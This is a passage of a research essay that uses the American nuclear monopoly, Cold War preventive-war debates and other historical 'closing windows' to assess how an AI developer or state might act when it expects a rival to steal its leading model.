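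The historian Kristie Macrakis took a less favourable view of the Stasi's programme. She argued that secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs, and that East Germany's own innovation suffered as it put more resources into stealing. If so, the country became less able to produce new technology while it was catching up with old technology. The same might happen to an AI follower, which would then be badly placed if the leader managed to protect its next model from theft.

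The spying seems to have done West German industry little harm. The 2017 version of the study found no effect on West German productivity growth, and the two countries' firms hardly competed for customers. This fits the view that theft takes away only exclusivity, which was worth little to a West German firm whose East German imitator sold to a different market. The study didn't examine whether West German firms changed their research plans or hurried to sell new products because of the spying, so it doesn't show how expected theft affects the leader.

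### Where states differ from firms

A firm whose rival becomes more productive can at worst lose its customers, but a state also has to consider what its rival might do by force. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, modelled this with two countries that each divide their resources between consumer goods and weapons. There is some chance of peace, and then each country keeps what it makes. Otherwise they fight over their combined output, and their weapons determine how much each gets.

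Suppose the follower acquires a better technology for making both consumer goods and weapons. Total output rises, which is good for both countries, but both also spend more on weapons. The follower always gains on balance, while the leader can lose if it started far ahead and conflict is likely.

In an illustrative case, conflict is certain, and each country's share of all the consumer goods produced equals its share of the weapons. The leader can produce 100 units in total and the follower 10. The follower makes only weapons, while the leader makes 23 units of weapons and ends up with 54 units of consumer goods. If the follower steals a technology that doubles its capacity to 20, it still makes only weapons. The leader then makes 29 units of weapons and ends up with 42 units of consumer goods.

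The effect reverses when the two countries are closer. If the follower's capacity rises from 60 to 80, the leader's payoff rises from 40 to 45, because the follower now also makes many consumer goods. The leader has the most to fear from theft, and the most to lose by letting the gap close partway, when the follower is far behind. However, a follower that far behind may lack the chips and engineers to make good use of what it steals.

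*Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022), which presents an earlier version of the model, also considers technology that is useful only for making consumer goods. A follower that gets better at making these goods gives up more of them for each weapon it builds, so it builds fewer weapons and the leader always gains. A would therefore benefit from the theft of an AI model that could only design furniture. But a leading AI model is likely to have both civilian and military uses, so the case of technology that improves both consumer goods and weapons is more relevant.

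What A wants to do about theft might therefore depend on whether A is a company or a state. A company mainly wants to protect its profits during the lead, and if it has enough chips, it can still earn good profits afterwards. A state may be worse off after the theft than if neither side had ever had M, even though it still has its own copy. A state therefore has a stronger reason than a company to stop the theft, or to use M to prepare for a better-armed rival.

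A company can also make money from a lead by selling it. Gilbert notes that inventors sometimes license know-how even without a patent, because the buyer needs teaching as well as information. The buyer might refuse to pay once it has learned enough, but the inventor can threaten to license the same know-how to the buyer's competitors. For A, licensing M to B would be a peaceful way to use the lead before it disappears, though B would pay less as the expected theft got closer. But A might refuse to sell because B could use the model militarily, and no court could make B keep to the terms.

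There is some evidence that states hold back technology for this kind of reason. Camacho and colleagues measured technology transfer by the patents that inventors took out across borders between 1995 and 2018, and conflict by sanctions. Where there was conflict, transfers from technologically advanced countries to less advanced ones were less frequent than other transfers. They were also less frequent when the technological gap was larger. Owners could refuse these transfers, so the data don't show what a leader does when it expects a rival to take the technology anyway.

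## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a copy of the Nagasaki bomb, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its lead looked decisive, but the Soviet Union was stealing its nuclear secrets. This is the closest historical case to A's monopoly on M. An important difference is that American leaders didn't know how much the Soviets had stolen. They mostly expected Soviet scientists to need several more years, and few thought theft would end the monopoly.

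| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Stalin orders a crash programme |
| September 1945 | Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet code clerk in Canada, defects and exposes a spy ring |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control |
| June 1948 to May 1949 | The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
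| Early 1950 | The physicist Klaus Fuchs confesses to spying, and Truman announces work on the hydrogen bomb |
| April 1950 | Truman receives NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy |
| June 1950 | North Korea invades the South |

### What the spies took

Soviet spying on the atomic bomb began years before one was built. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarises a history by David Holloway, a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway adds that a British report on how to build it reached Moscow the next month, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected that such good information was a trap.

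The most valuable spy was Fuchs, who joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as part of a British team. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb and explained implosion, a way of setting off plutonium by squeezing it with explosives. Other spies helped too. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the engineer Oscar Seborer passed on design information from Los Alamos, and that his role stayed hidden for 70 years.

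The theft lag was therefore close to zero. Agents had told Moscow to expect a plutonium test in July 1945, though they got the day wrong. But the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, because it needed uranium and plutonium as well as a design. In August 1945 Soviet officials didn't know where they would get enough uranium. Later they had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it.

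For a thief who copies M, the closest equivalent to the Soviet uranium shortage is a shortage of chips. Nearly all of the American lead came from the time the Soviets needed for set-up, while B's set-up takes only two months in the example with invented dates.

Historians think the spies made a modest difference to when the Soviets got the bomb. Burr (2009), drawing on Holloway's work, says they saved the Soviets a year or two, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Without them, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four. Soviet physicists were already strong, and in 1941 they had calculated independently that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. The Soviets also found 100 tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought this alone had saved a year in building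 their first experimental reactor.

### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

American intelligence produced its first forecast of a Soviet bomb in October 1946 and revised it several times. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates of the Office of Reports and Estimates, the CIA's analytical branch.

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
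| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | No single date, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet test came five days after the last of these estimates. Their most probable date was almost four years too late. Even the earliest date, which the memorandum in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* calls only "remotely possible", was ten months too late. British intelligence forecast January 1951, which was closer than the most probable American date.

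On 9 September, the CIA's director gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis (Burr, 2019). On 20 September, the office's analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Three days later, Truman announced that the Soviets had tested one. The director told Congress that the estimate was off by only a few months, which was roughly true of the earliest date the office had given. A senator who had seen the mid-1953 date called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

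The analysts mainly misjudged the Soviet supply of uranium. The United States controlled most of the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1% or 2%. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that his country controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But the Soviets found more uranium once they looked, especially in East Germany.

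There was good evidence of this at the time. In January 1947 a source in the East German town of Bitterfeld reported that a chemical plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Analysts calculated that the shipments could support two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviets couldn't have enough uranium to run them. Steury finds it incredible in retrospect that they paid so little attention to the reports.

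American officials also underestimated the effect of Soviet spying. Western governments had known since September 1945 that Soviet agents had penetrated the atomic programme, because Gouzenko had exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working on it in Canada. Yet *Atomic Secrets* (2016) says that the hunt for atomic spies did not get fully under way until after the Soviet test. The CIA's analysts thought that a shortage of high-grade ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from espionage or from captured German scientists.

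Spying accounts for at most about half of the error. If spying saved the Soviets two years, they would have tested a bomb in August 1951 without it, still nearly two years before the most probable date. The larger mistake was to underestimate what the Soviet Union could do on its own once Stalin had made the bomb his top priority. Analysts who expect a shortage of chips to stop B from using M could make a similar mistake.

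The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 20 months after the target date its government had set in 1946, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

### What the United States did with its lead

The United States used its first atomic bombs to make Japan surrender. Truman also thought they would help him deal with Stalin, and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, hoped to use the monopoly to pressure Moscow. The monopoly had nearly the opposite effect. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the Soviets took a harder line than the Americans had expected, because Stalin feared that any concession would invite more demands. The next year, he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

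Truman didn't make explicit nuclear threats. In Holloway's judgement, he came closest during the Berlin blockade, when the Soviets cut the roads and railways into the western half of the city. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29s to Europe, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima. These aircraft weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs, but sending them signalled that the United States might use such weapons to defend Western Europe. American and British planes kept the city supplied until the Soviets lifted the blockade.

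The United States also made a conditional offer to give up its monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and the talks failed.

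Both sides faced a commitment problem. The Soviets would have had to stop their own programme and trust the Americans to disarm later, while the Americans would have had to disarm and trust the Soviets not to build bombs in secret. The two governments had also never discussed what the bomb meant for them between Hiroshima and the opening of the talks, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's interview with Holloway. Holloway thinks an earlier approach might have made relations less hostile, but that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

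Waiting made a deal with the Soviets harder. By 1950 American officials noted that the Soviets could now make bombs more quickly after breaking an agreement than anyone had assumed in 1946. They could also hide more material from inspectors as their stocks grew. A leader that hopes to trade its lead for an agreement therefore faces some use-it-or-lose-it pressure to negotiate soon.

The most lasting result of the monopoly may have been NATO. Holloway argues that the bomb gave Americans the confidence to make security commitments, above all the promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The alliance outlasted the monopoly, as the software repairs in Project Glasswing would outlast an AI developer's lead.

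Otherwise the United States acted as if it had plenty of time. It sent most of its soldiers home and at first expanded its bomb stockpile slowly. It put more effort into prolonging its lead, by buying up foreign uranium jointly with Britain and restricting exports of equipment the Soviets might use to process their own.

### Calls for a preventive war

According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were among those who thought the West should deal with Stalin while only the United States had the bomb, just as it should have dealt with Hitler earlier. Russell wanted the West to demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and to be ready to fight if it refused.

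Truman may have had similar moments. Bas and Coe quote a note he wrote to himself in June 1946, the month of the Baruch Plan: "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". He went on to imagine the United Nations at work and a free world. The note reads more like an outburst than a plan, and nothing came of it.

Military officers worried more about what would happen once the Soviets had bombs too. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) explains that they saw no complete defence against bombers, so destroying an enemy's bombers before they took off seemed safest. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, went further and held that an enemy that builds a force intended to destroy the United States has already committed an act of war, so attacking it is self-defence. In a secret memo to the Navy, Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive war with heavy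 use of nuclear weapons.

Their ideas reached President Truman. In 1947 a board that included Ofstie reported on the previous year's atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. It concluded that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could seriously damage the country, and that it should change its traditional view of what counts as aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider this and marked the paragraphs proposing it for him. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, described the proposal as a law that would make it the president's duty to respond to "incipient attack" with atomic weapons. The phrase could justify either a preemptive strike on bombers on the runway or a preventive strike on factories that might produce bombers in five years.

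The best-known public appeals for preventive war came in 1950, about a year after the Soviet test. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing even to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

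Matthews and Anderson spoke after the monopoly had ended, when the Soviets had the bomb but could not yet do much with it. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951, whereas the United States had nearly 300 bombs by June 1950. The United States was more able to devastate the Soviet Union after it lost the monopoly than it had been for most of the time it had one. If A had most of the world's chips, something similar could happen after the theft of M, in which case A's window would not close when B got M running.

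In his memoirs Truman dismissed preventive war: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against using such later statements to interpret the early years. The war plans of the late 1940s aimed to win a war by destroying Soviet industry rather than to deter one, and an early atomic attack fitted easily into them.

### How NSC-68 answered

The fullest official answer is in *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950). Truman had asked in January 1950 for a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that the diplomat Paul Nitze led the small team that wrote NSC 68 between February and April, when he thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn.

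In the chapters on atomic weapons, which the National Defense University reprinted in *Forging the Strategy of Containment*, Nitze's team estimated that by 1954 the Soviets would be able to seriously damage American cities and industry in a surprise attack. This new deadline gave the United States about four years in which it could strike without much risk to its own territory. The team considered a preventive war in those years and called the case for it powerful, but rejected the idea.

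NSC-68 rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union partly for a military reason, which was that it probably wouldn't work. The text published by Air & Space Forces Magazine accepts that the United States could deal the Soviet Union a powerful atomic blow, but doesn't expect the blow to make Moscow surrender. Soviet armies could still take most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would ruin the countries the United States was trying to protect.

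Their other reason was moral and political. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". Even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just, so the winner would find it hard to build a stable order. They also thought that defeating the Soviet state would do little to defeat communism as an idea.

NSC 68 ruled out preventive attack but allowed a preemptive one if it was demonstrably a response to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". It predicted that preemption would become more tempting. Once both sides had large arsenals, each might gain so much from surprise that the weapons would be "an incitement to war". This pressure to strike first can remain after the window for preventive action has closed.

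NSC-68 recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied forces instead of war. The aim was to lengthen the window of American advantage so that the 1954 date would be "pushed into the future", a phrase quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

### Why the United States held back

Historians have offered several explanations for American restraint. The first is that a war would have required too much sacrifice. During the monopoly the United States had too few bombs and bombers to cover its Soviet targets, and it knew too little about the Soviet nuclear programme to destroy it in a limited attack. In May 1949 a military committee studying the likely effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities concluded that the attacks would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not defeat the country and might make its people more willing to fight.

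In the war plan they approved that December, the Joint Chiefs instead expected that Western forces would be too weak to hold Western Europe and would fall back to Britain and North Africa. From there they would bomb the Soviet Union and fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had against Germany. On this view the monopoly was never decisive. In the bargaining model's terms, A's chance of a quick victory was lower than it appeared, and the cost of the war was enormous.

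An objection to this explanation is that the United States chose to be unprepared. Bas and Coe point out that once it began rearming in 1950, it expanded its arsenal and strengthened its forces in Europe in only two years. It could have done the same from 1946 to 1948 if it had wanted the option of a preventive war. The prospect of heavy losses may explain why it didn't attack in a particular month, but not why it did so little to reduce them.

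Moral objections could explain both. *Historical Trends on Preemption* lists a strong American aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason for restraint. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) claims more generally that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, and that declining democracies had turned to alliances, rearmament or accommodation with the rival. The United States formed alliances and rearmed.

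Statements of principle against war are easy to make when the military advice is also against it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work H-Diplo reviewed, argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars believe. The Joint Chiefs' support for a change of policy fits his argument. Moral objections probably mattered a good deal to Truman, but it is hard to say what he would have done if his generals had promised a quick victory.

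The explanation most relevant to AI is the belief that there was plenty of time. If the Soviets would probably need until 1953 to build a bomb, Truman could put off both a preventive war and the preparations for it. Bas and Coe offer this in addition to the other explanations, and admit that their model can't show whether it was necessary.

A complacent forecast may explain why Washington hardly prepared for a preventive war before 1949, but what happened in 1950 suggests that it was not the main reason the United States never fought one. By then Truman's advisers knew that they had been wrong and took a new deadline of 1954 very seriously, but they still rejected war. By 1952 rearmament had removed much of the practical difficulty, and the United States still didn't attack.

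### After the lead had gone

Losing the monopoly made the United States work much harder on the hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos had studied during and after the war without finding a workable design. Five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced that the country would develop one. In November 1952 it tested a 10-megaton device, several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviets tested an intermediate type nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the new lead lasted at most three years.

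American defence spending also tripled between 1950 and 1953, but the Soviet bomb was only part of the reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68* says Truman was trying to cut the defence budget and responded to the proposed build-up by asking what it would cost. The proposal might have gone no further if North Korea hadn't invaded the South in June 1950.

Burr explains that the Soviets kept their test secret so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up its nuclear work. They did not know that American aircraft were collecting radioactive dust. A thief that has copied M would have the same motive for hiding the copy, even if it did not fear attack.

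Historians disagree about whether the Soviet bomb also made Stalin bolder. Burr thinks it encouraged him to support the invasion of South Korea. Holloway doubts that it mattered much, because Soviet leaders told North Korea not to attack four weeks after the test and Stalin changed his mind only in January 1950. By then the communists had won in China, and the Soviet Union had barely enough plutonium for three bombs. If Holloway is right, the end of the monopoly did the United States less immediate harm than its leaders feared.

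### The two predictions

The American record before 1949 can't confirm that expecting theft slows a race, because the US government didn't expect theft to matter. It relaxed because it thought it was far ahead. When it discovered that it wasn't, it started a race for the hydrogen bomb. This fits the models in which a close rival makes a leader work harder, and the earlier scenario in which a government recognizes the danger only after a theft.

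The Soviet record fits less well with the argument that easy theft makes a follower less anxious. Stalin knew that his spies inside the American project were sending excellent material, yet instead of going slowly he told Kurchatov to spare no expense, in a country that had just lost some 26 million people. The stolen design reduced the cost of building a bomb but not the value of having one, and he still needed the factories to benefit from it. An AI follower that could steal a working model might well be less anxious, but perhaps not if it also had to find the chips.

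The opposing prediction, that a leader hurries to use a lead it expects to lose, also fits the evidence poorly if using the lead means war. The United States had a rival that it considered a mortal enemy, a weapon that the rival lacked and generals who wanted to act. It did not attack before the deadline it had wrongly estimated, or before the one it set in 1950. This is only one case, and the war would have killed millions of people, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a government would refrain from a secret cyberattack on B's data centres.

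The case would be a better test of expected theft if Truman had learned in late 1945 what Fuchs had given away. He would have had good reason to expect a Soviet bomb by about 1949, and the argument for war would have been stronger in a bargaining model. But he could not have recovered the design, and the warning would have come while the United States had very few bombs and was bringing its army home. Rearming took two years even in the emergency of 1950. An AI leader with a six-month window would have far less time to prepare, so whether it could use M by force might depend on what it had ready before M was finished.

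## Other closing windows, and studies of how often states act on them

The American nuclear monopoly is a single case, and other governments that expected to lose an advantage did go to war. In the six cases below, the rivals were building or buying what they lacked, and nobody expected theft to end the advantage. But each leader had at least a rough idea of when force would become less effective, as A does with M.

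| Case | Advantage | Expected end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Maori tribes, early 19th century | Muskets that other tribes lacked | Soon, once European ships traded elsewhere | Attacked |
| Britain, 1906 | The only modern battleship in service | When Germany had built its own | Held back |
| Germany, 1914 | An army that might beat France and Russia together | 1917 | Risked a war, then began it |
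| Japan, 1941 | Naval superiority in the Pacific, and a stock of oil | Between 1942 and 1944 | Attacked |
| Israel, 1956 | A better army than Egypt's | When Egypt had learned to use new weapons | Attacked |
| United States, 1963–64 | The ability to strike China without nuclear retaliation | 1964 or 1965 | Held back |

### Germany in 1914

By 1914 Russia was enlarging its army and improving its railways, a program it planned to finish by 1917. According to Levy, in *Preventive War*, German generals thought they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to beat Russia and its ally France together. In July 1914, as Austria prepared to punish Serbia for the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne, the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, argued that "we shall never hit it again so well as we do now".

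Historians disagree about how much this reasoning influenced the decision. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilise first. Van Evera argues that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had a more limited aim and wanted Austria to crush Serbia quickly. On this reading, Bethmann did not seek a great war, but he accepted the risk that Russia and France would intervene because he thought a war in 1914 would go better for Germany than one a year or two later.

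If Van Evera is right, a closing window can be dangerous even if it would never make the leader order an attack. A might handle a naval confrontation with B more recklessly in May than in August, because A alone would still have M if war broke out in May.

Germany had also passed up what looks like a better chance to attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution.

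### Japan in 1941

Japan began a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States did not respond in earnest until 1940. Japanese leaders therefore expected to be stronger in the Pacific for a short time, until new American ships arrived between 1942 and 1944. In July 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had at most two years' supply, after which its navy would be unable to sail. In December it attacked the United States, which had about ten times its industrial power.

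The deadline damaged how Japan's leaders made the decision. In early September they gave themselves until 10 October to decide on war. They missed that date, but on 23 October the army chief of staff still refused to allow four or five days for further study. The foreign minister complained that talks with the United States were in trouble because he had to finish them so quickly. Van Evera finds that the top policy group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. He also thinks a delay until spring 1942 might have prevented the war, because Japan's plans assumed that Germany would win in Europe, and by then this looked doubtful.

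Scholars disagree about whether the decision was foolish. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that it was rational, given Japan's alternatives. Dale Copeland traces Japan's desperation to the trade restrictions of the Depression, which made its leaders expect a long economic and military decline.

The case fits poorly with theories in which a leader attacks a follower that is catching up, because here the follower attacked. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, explain this with a model in which the follower needs imported raw materials and the leader can block them. If the follower relies more on these imports each year, it can become weaker in a war even while its economy grows faster than the leader's. It may then attack before its position gets worse. Bonfatti and O'Rourke don't claim that this alone explains the Pacific war, and they note that such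 wars are too rare for a statistical test.

Chips could be the equivalent of oil in an AI race. If B's AI industry depended more each year on foreign chips that A could cut off, B might be the state with the closing window, and stealing M would not relieve this pressure.

### Weapons that a rival can buy

In 1955 Egypt agreed to buy a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia. Israeli leaders expected their military advantage to disappear once Egyptian forces had learned to use the new weapons. Levy reports that the case for attacking first was stronger because Israeli leaders thought a "second round" of war with Egypt was inevitable and had failed to get comparable arms from France or the United States.

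Israel attacked in October 1956. By then it had another temporary advantage, because Britain and France wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal and were willing to fight alongside Israel. France had also begun to send Israel modern weapons that year, so the arms deal can't be the whole explanation. Egypt was also blocking Israeli shipping, and armed raiders were crossing the border. Levy thinks it would be misleading to call this a preventive war, because even if the preventive motive was necessary, other causes were too.

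The Musket Wars more closely resemble the situation of an AI leader that expects theft, because the attackers had a new technology and expected it to spread. In the early 19th century, European trading and whaling ships began to visit northern New Zealand, and the Maori tribes there got muskets before tribes further south. Fighting between tribes had usually been brief and local, with few deaths, but the northern tribes now launched long-distance raids to destroy or enslave other tribes. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

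Bas and Coe interpret these wars as preventive. The northern tribes knew that European ships would soon trade elsewhere, so they attacked while their neighbours had no muskets. Bas and Coe's model predicts war when a shift in power is large and likely to come soon, as this one was. But they infer the motive from the circumstances and don't quote any chief who explained an attack this way. Many accounts give more weight to revenge for earlier defeats. Tribes had also begun to grow potatoes, which could feed warriors on longer expeditions. And muskets made attacking easier, so a tribe might have raided its neighbours even if it expected to keep its monopoly forever.

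The northern tribes could not stop the ships and Israel could not stop Czechoslovakia, so both attacked the supplier's customers instead. An AI leader might have less reason to do this. If a company in a third country published the weights of a model as good as M, A's monopoly would end everywhere at once, and attacking B would not restore it.

### Britain after HMS Dreadnought

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 with ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and turbine engines that made it faster than any of them. It made every other battleship look out of date, including Britain's own. Germany copied the idea and had its first ship of this type in service by October 1909, so Britain's technical lead lasted less than three years.

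Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet. He was referring to 1807, when Britain attacked neutral Denmark and seized its ships to keep them from Napoleon. The king replied that Fisher must be mad, and the government never took up the proposal. Historians disagree about whether Fisher meant it seriously or just enjoyed shocking people.

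Fisher first made this suggestion in 1904, before Britain had begun to build the Dreadnought, and repeated it in 1908. He wanted to destroy the German fleet while it was still small, an older and larger window, so he was not reacting only to the new ship and the likelihood that Germany would copy it.

Britain built more ships instead. In 1909 the government agreed to pay for eight in one year, and when war came in 1914 Britain still outnumbered Germany in modern battleships. Like the United States after 1949, it lost its monopoly but kept its advantage because it could build faster.

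Talk of a strike still frightened people in Germany. In January 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the naval port of Kiel, and some parents kept their children home from school. German naval planners already spoke of a "danger zone", the years in which their fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself.

### The United States and China's bomb

In the early 1960s American officials expected China to become the fifth country with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent this. The options included attacking Chinese nuclear plants with small nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme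 or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

In 1964, after Kennedy's death, a State Department study concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. American intelligence had predicted in August that the test would probably not come before the end of the year, but China carried it out on 16 October.

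Historians disagree about how close Kennedy came to acting. His request for Khrushchev's help suggests he was serious, but governments also study many options they never intend to use. Johnson's decision not to attack is easier to explain, because even after China's test the United States would have thousands of nuclear weapons and China only a few. The United States was losing the ability to attack China without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it was not about to become the weaker side.

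### Van Evera's tests

Van Evera tested his theory of windows on Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954. If windows matter, states that face large ones should, for example, be more willing to attack and more hurried in diplomacy than other states, and their behaviour should change as the windows open and close. Leaders should also give the window as a reason for their policies, and officials who see a large window should favour tougher policies than officials who see a small one.

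Japan fits the theory well. Germany is a harder test, because Hitler's ideology and his windows favoured different wars. He wanted land in the east and had no great wish to conquer western Europe. But Germany spent about twice as much on arms as Britain and France together in 1937 and 1938, and Hitler knew that they would catch up. He attacked France in 1940 after telling his generals that the moment was favourable and might not be six months later. Van Evera concludes that windows explain the wars in the west better than ideology does, although ideology, not windows, explains Hitler's war against the Jews.

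The American case covers the years after the nuclear monopoly, when rearmament gave the United States a large but temporary advantage. US policy became tougher as American forces grew. In 1950 and 1951 the United States planned only a mild response if the Soviets cut off West Berlin. From 1952 it planned to send troops to reopen the routes, and to fight a general war if the Soviets attacked the city. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war at the best available moment.

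It never did, and Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction. He explains that American leaders expected their superiority to turn into parity, not inferiority. They also thought a war would bring heavy losses and be unpopular with their allies, and Soviet policy had softened after Stalin's death. He concludes that under such conditions a window can make a state risk war but not start one.

These tests rely on Van Evera's reading of documents and decisions, so they don't measure how much a window raises the chance of war. He also acknowledges that he did not test the most obvious prediction, that wars are more common when and where windows are larger. That would have required measuring windows worldwide and throughout history.

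### Wars are easier to find than unused windows

Van Evera estimates that nine major wars since 1756 arguably arose from windows, or from leaders' mistaken belief in them. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started out as a preventive war". Even if Taylor was right, A's rivals couldn't infer from this how likely A is to attack.

Suppose that over two centuries there were 400 closing windows, and that states attacked in 20 of them. Another 5 wars began for unrelated reasons. A historian who studied all 25 wars would find that closing windows led to 80% of them, but states attacked in only 5% of the closing windows. Historians usually start from wars, which leave archives and memoirs. A government that notices a window, discusses it briefly and does nothing may leave no record.

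This is an example of selection bias, in which the way researchers choose cases distorts the answer, and it makes windows look more dangerous than they are. Richard Ned Lebow took up the neglected question in *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984), and was sceptical that they usually do. Levy gives several examples of states that didn't. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the 19th century, and Britain and France did not attack Germany in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland before his rearmament was complete.

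What leaders say is also an unreliable guide to why they go to war. A leader who wants a war for other reasons may point to a closing window to persuade reluctant colleagues. Hitler used this argument on his generals in 1939, and Van Evera thinks they might have plotted against him if he hadn't. The argument mattered, but it may not have been Hitler's own reason for going to war.

Some biases make closing windows look safer than they are. A rising state that fears an attack may make concessions or hide its ambitions until the danger has passed, and historians may not notice that a threat produced the quiet period. A count of wars also misses secret sabotage, the kind of action an AI leader might find most tempting.

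### Democracies

Schweller claimed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. He relied on a standard list of 118 international wars between 1816 and 1980, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Of these, 67 were between states, and most of the rest were colonial.

Schweller limits the claim to wars against strong opponents, because he thinks democratic publics object less to attacking weak ones. It is therefore debatable whether Israel's 1956 war contradicts the claim, but Levy considers it too strong. American leaders also used fear of a future Iraqi bomb as a main argument for invading Iraq in 2003. Levy does find it plausible that democracies are less likely than other states to fight preventive wars. A democratic leader who starts a war now suffers politically if it goes badly, whereas a successor may have to deal with the results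 of waiting. But psychology experiments suggest that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a leader whose window is closing faces a loss.

A record of no wars is also weaker evidence than it seems. If democracies had faced 20 serious windows and never attacked, the true chance of an attack in each window could still be as high as about 14%. Dictatorships often hold back too. Schweller notes that France, then under an emperor, stayed out of the war of 1866 that allowed Prussia to dominate Germany.

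### Attacks on nuclear programmes

An air strike or sabotage operation against B's data centres would be much smaller than a war. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which are also attempts to delay a technology by destroying the places that produce it. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. None of the target states had nuclear weapons yet.

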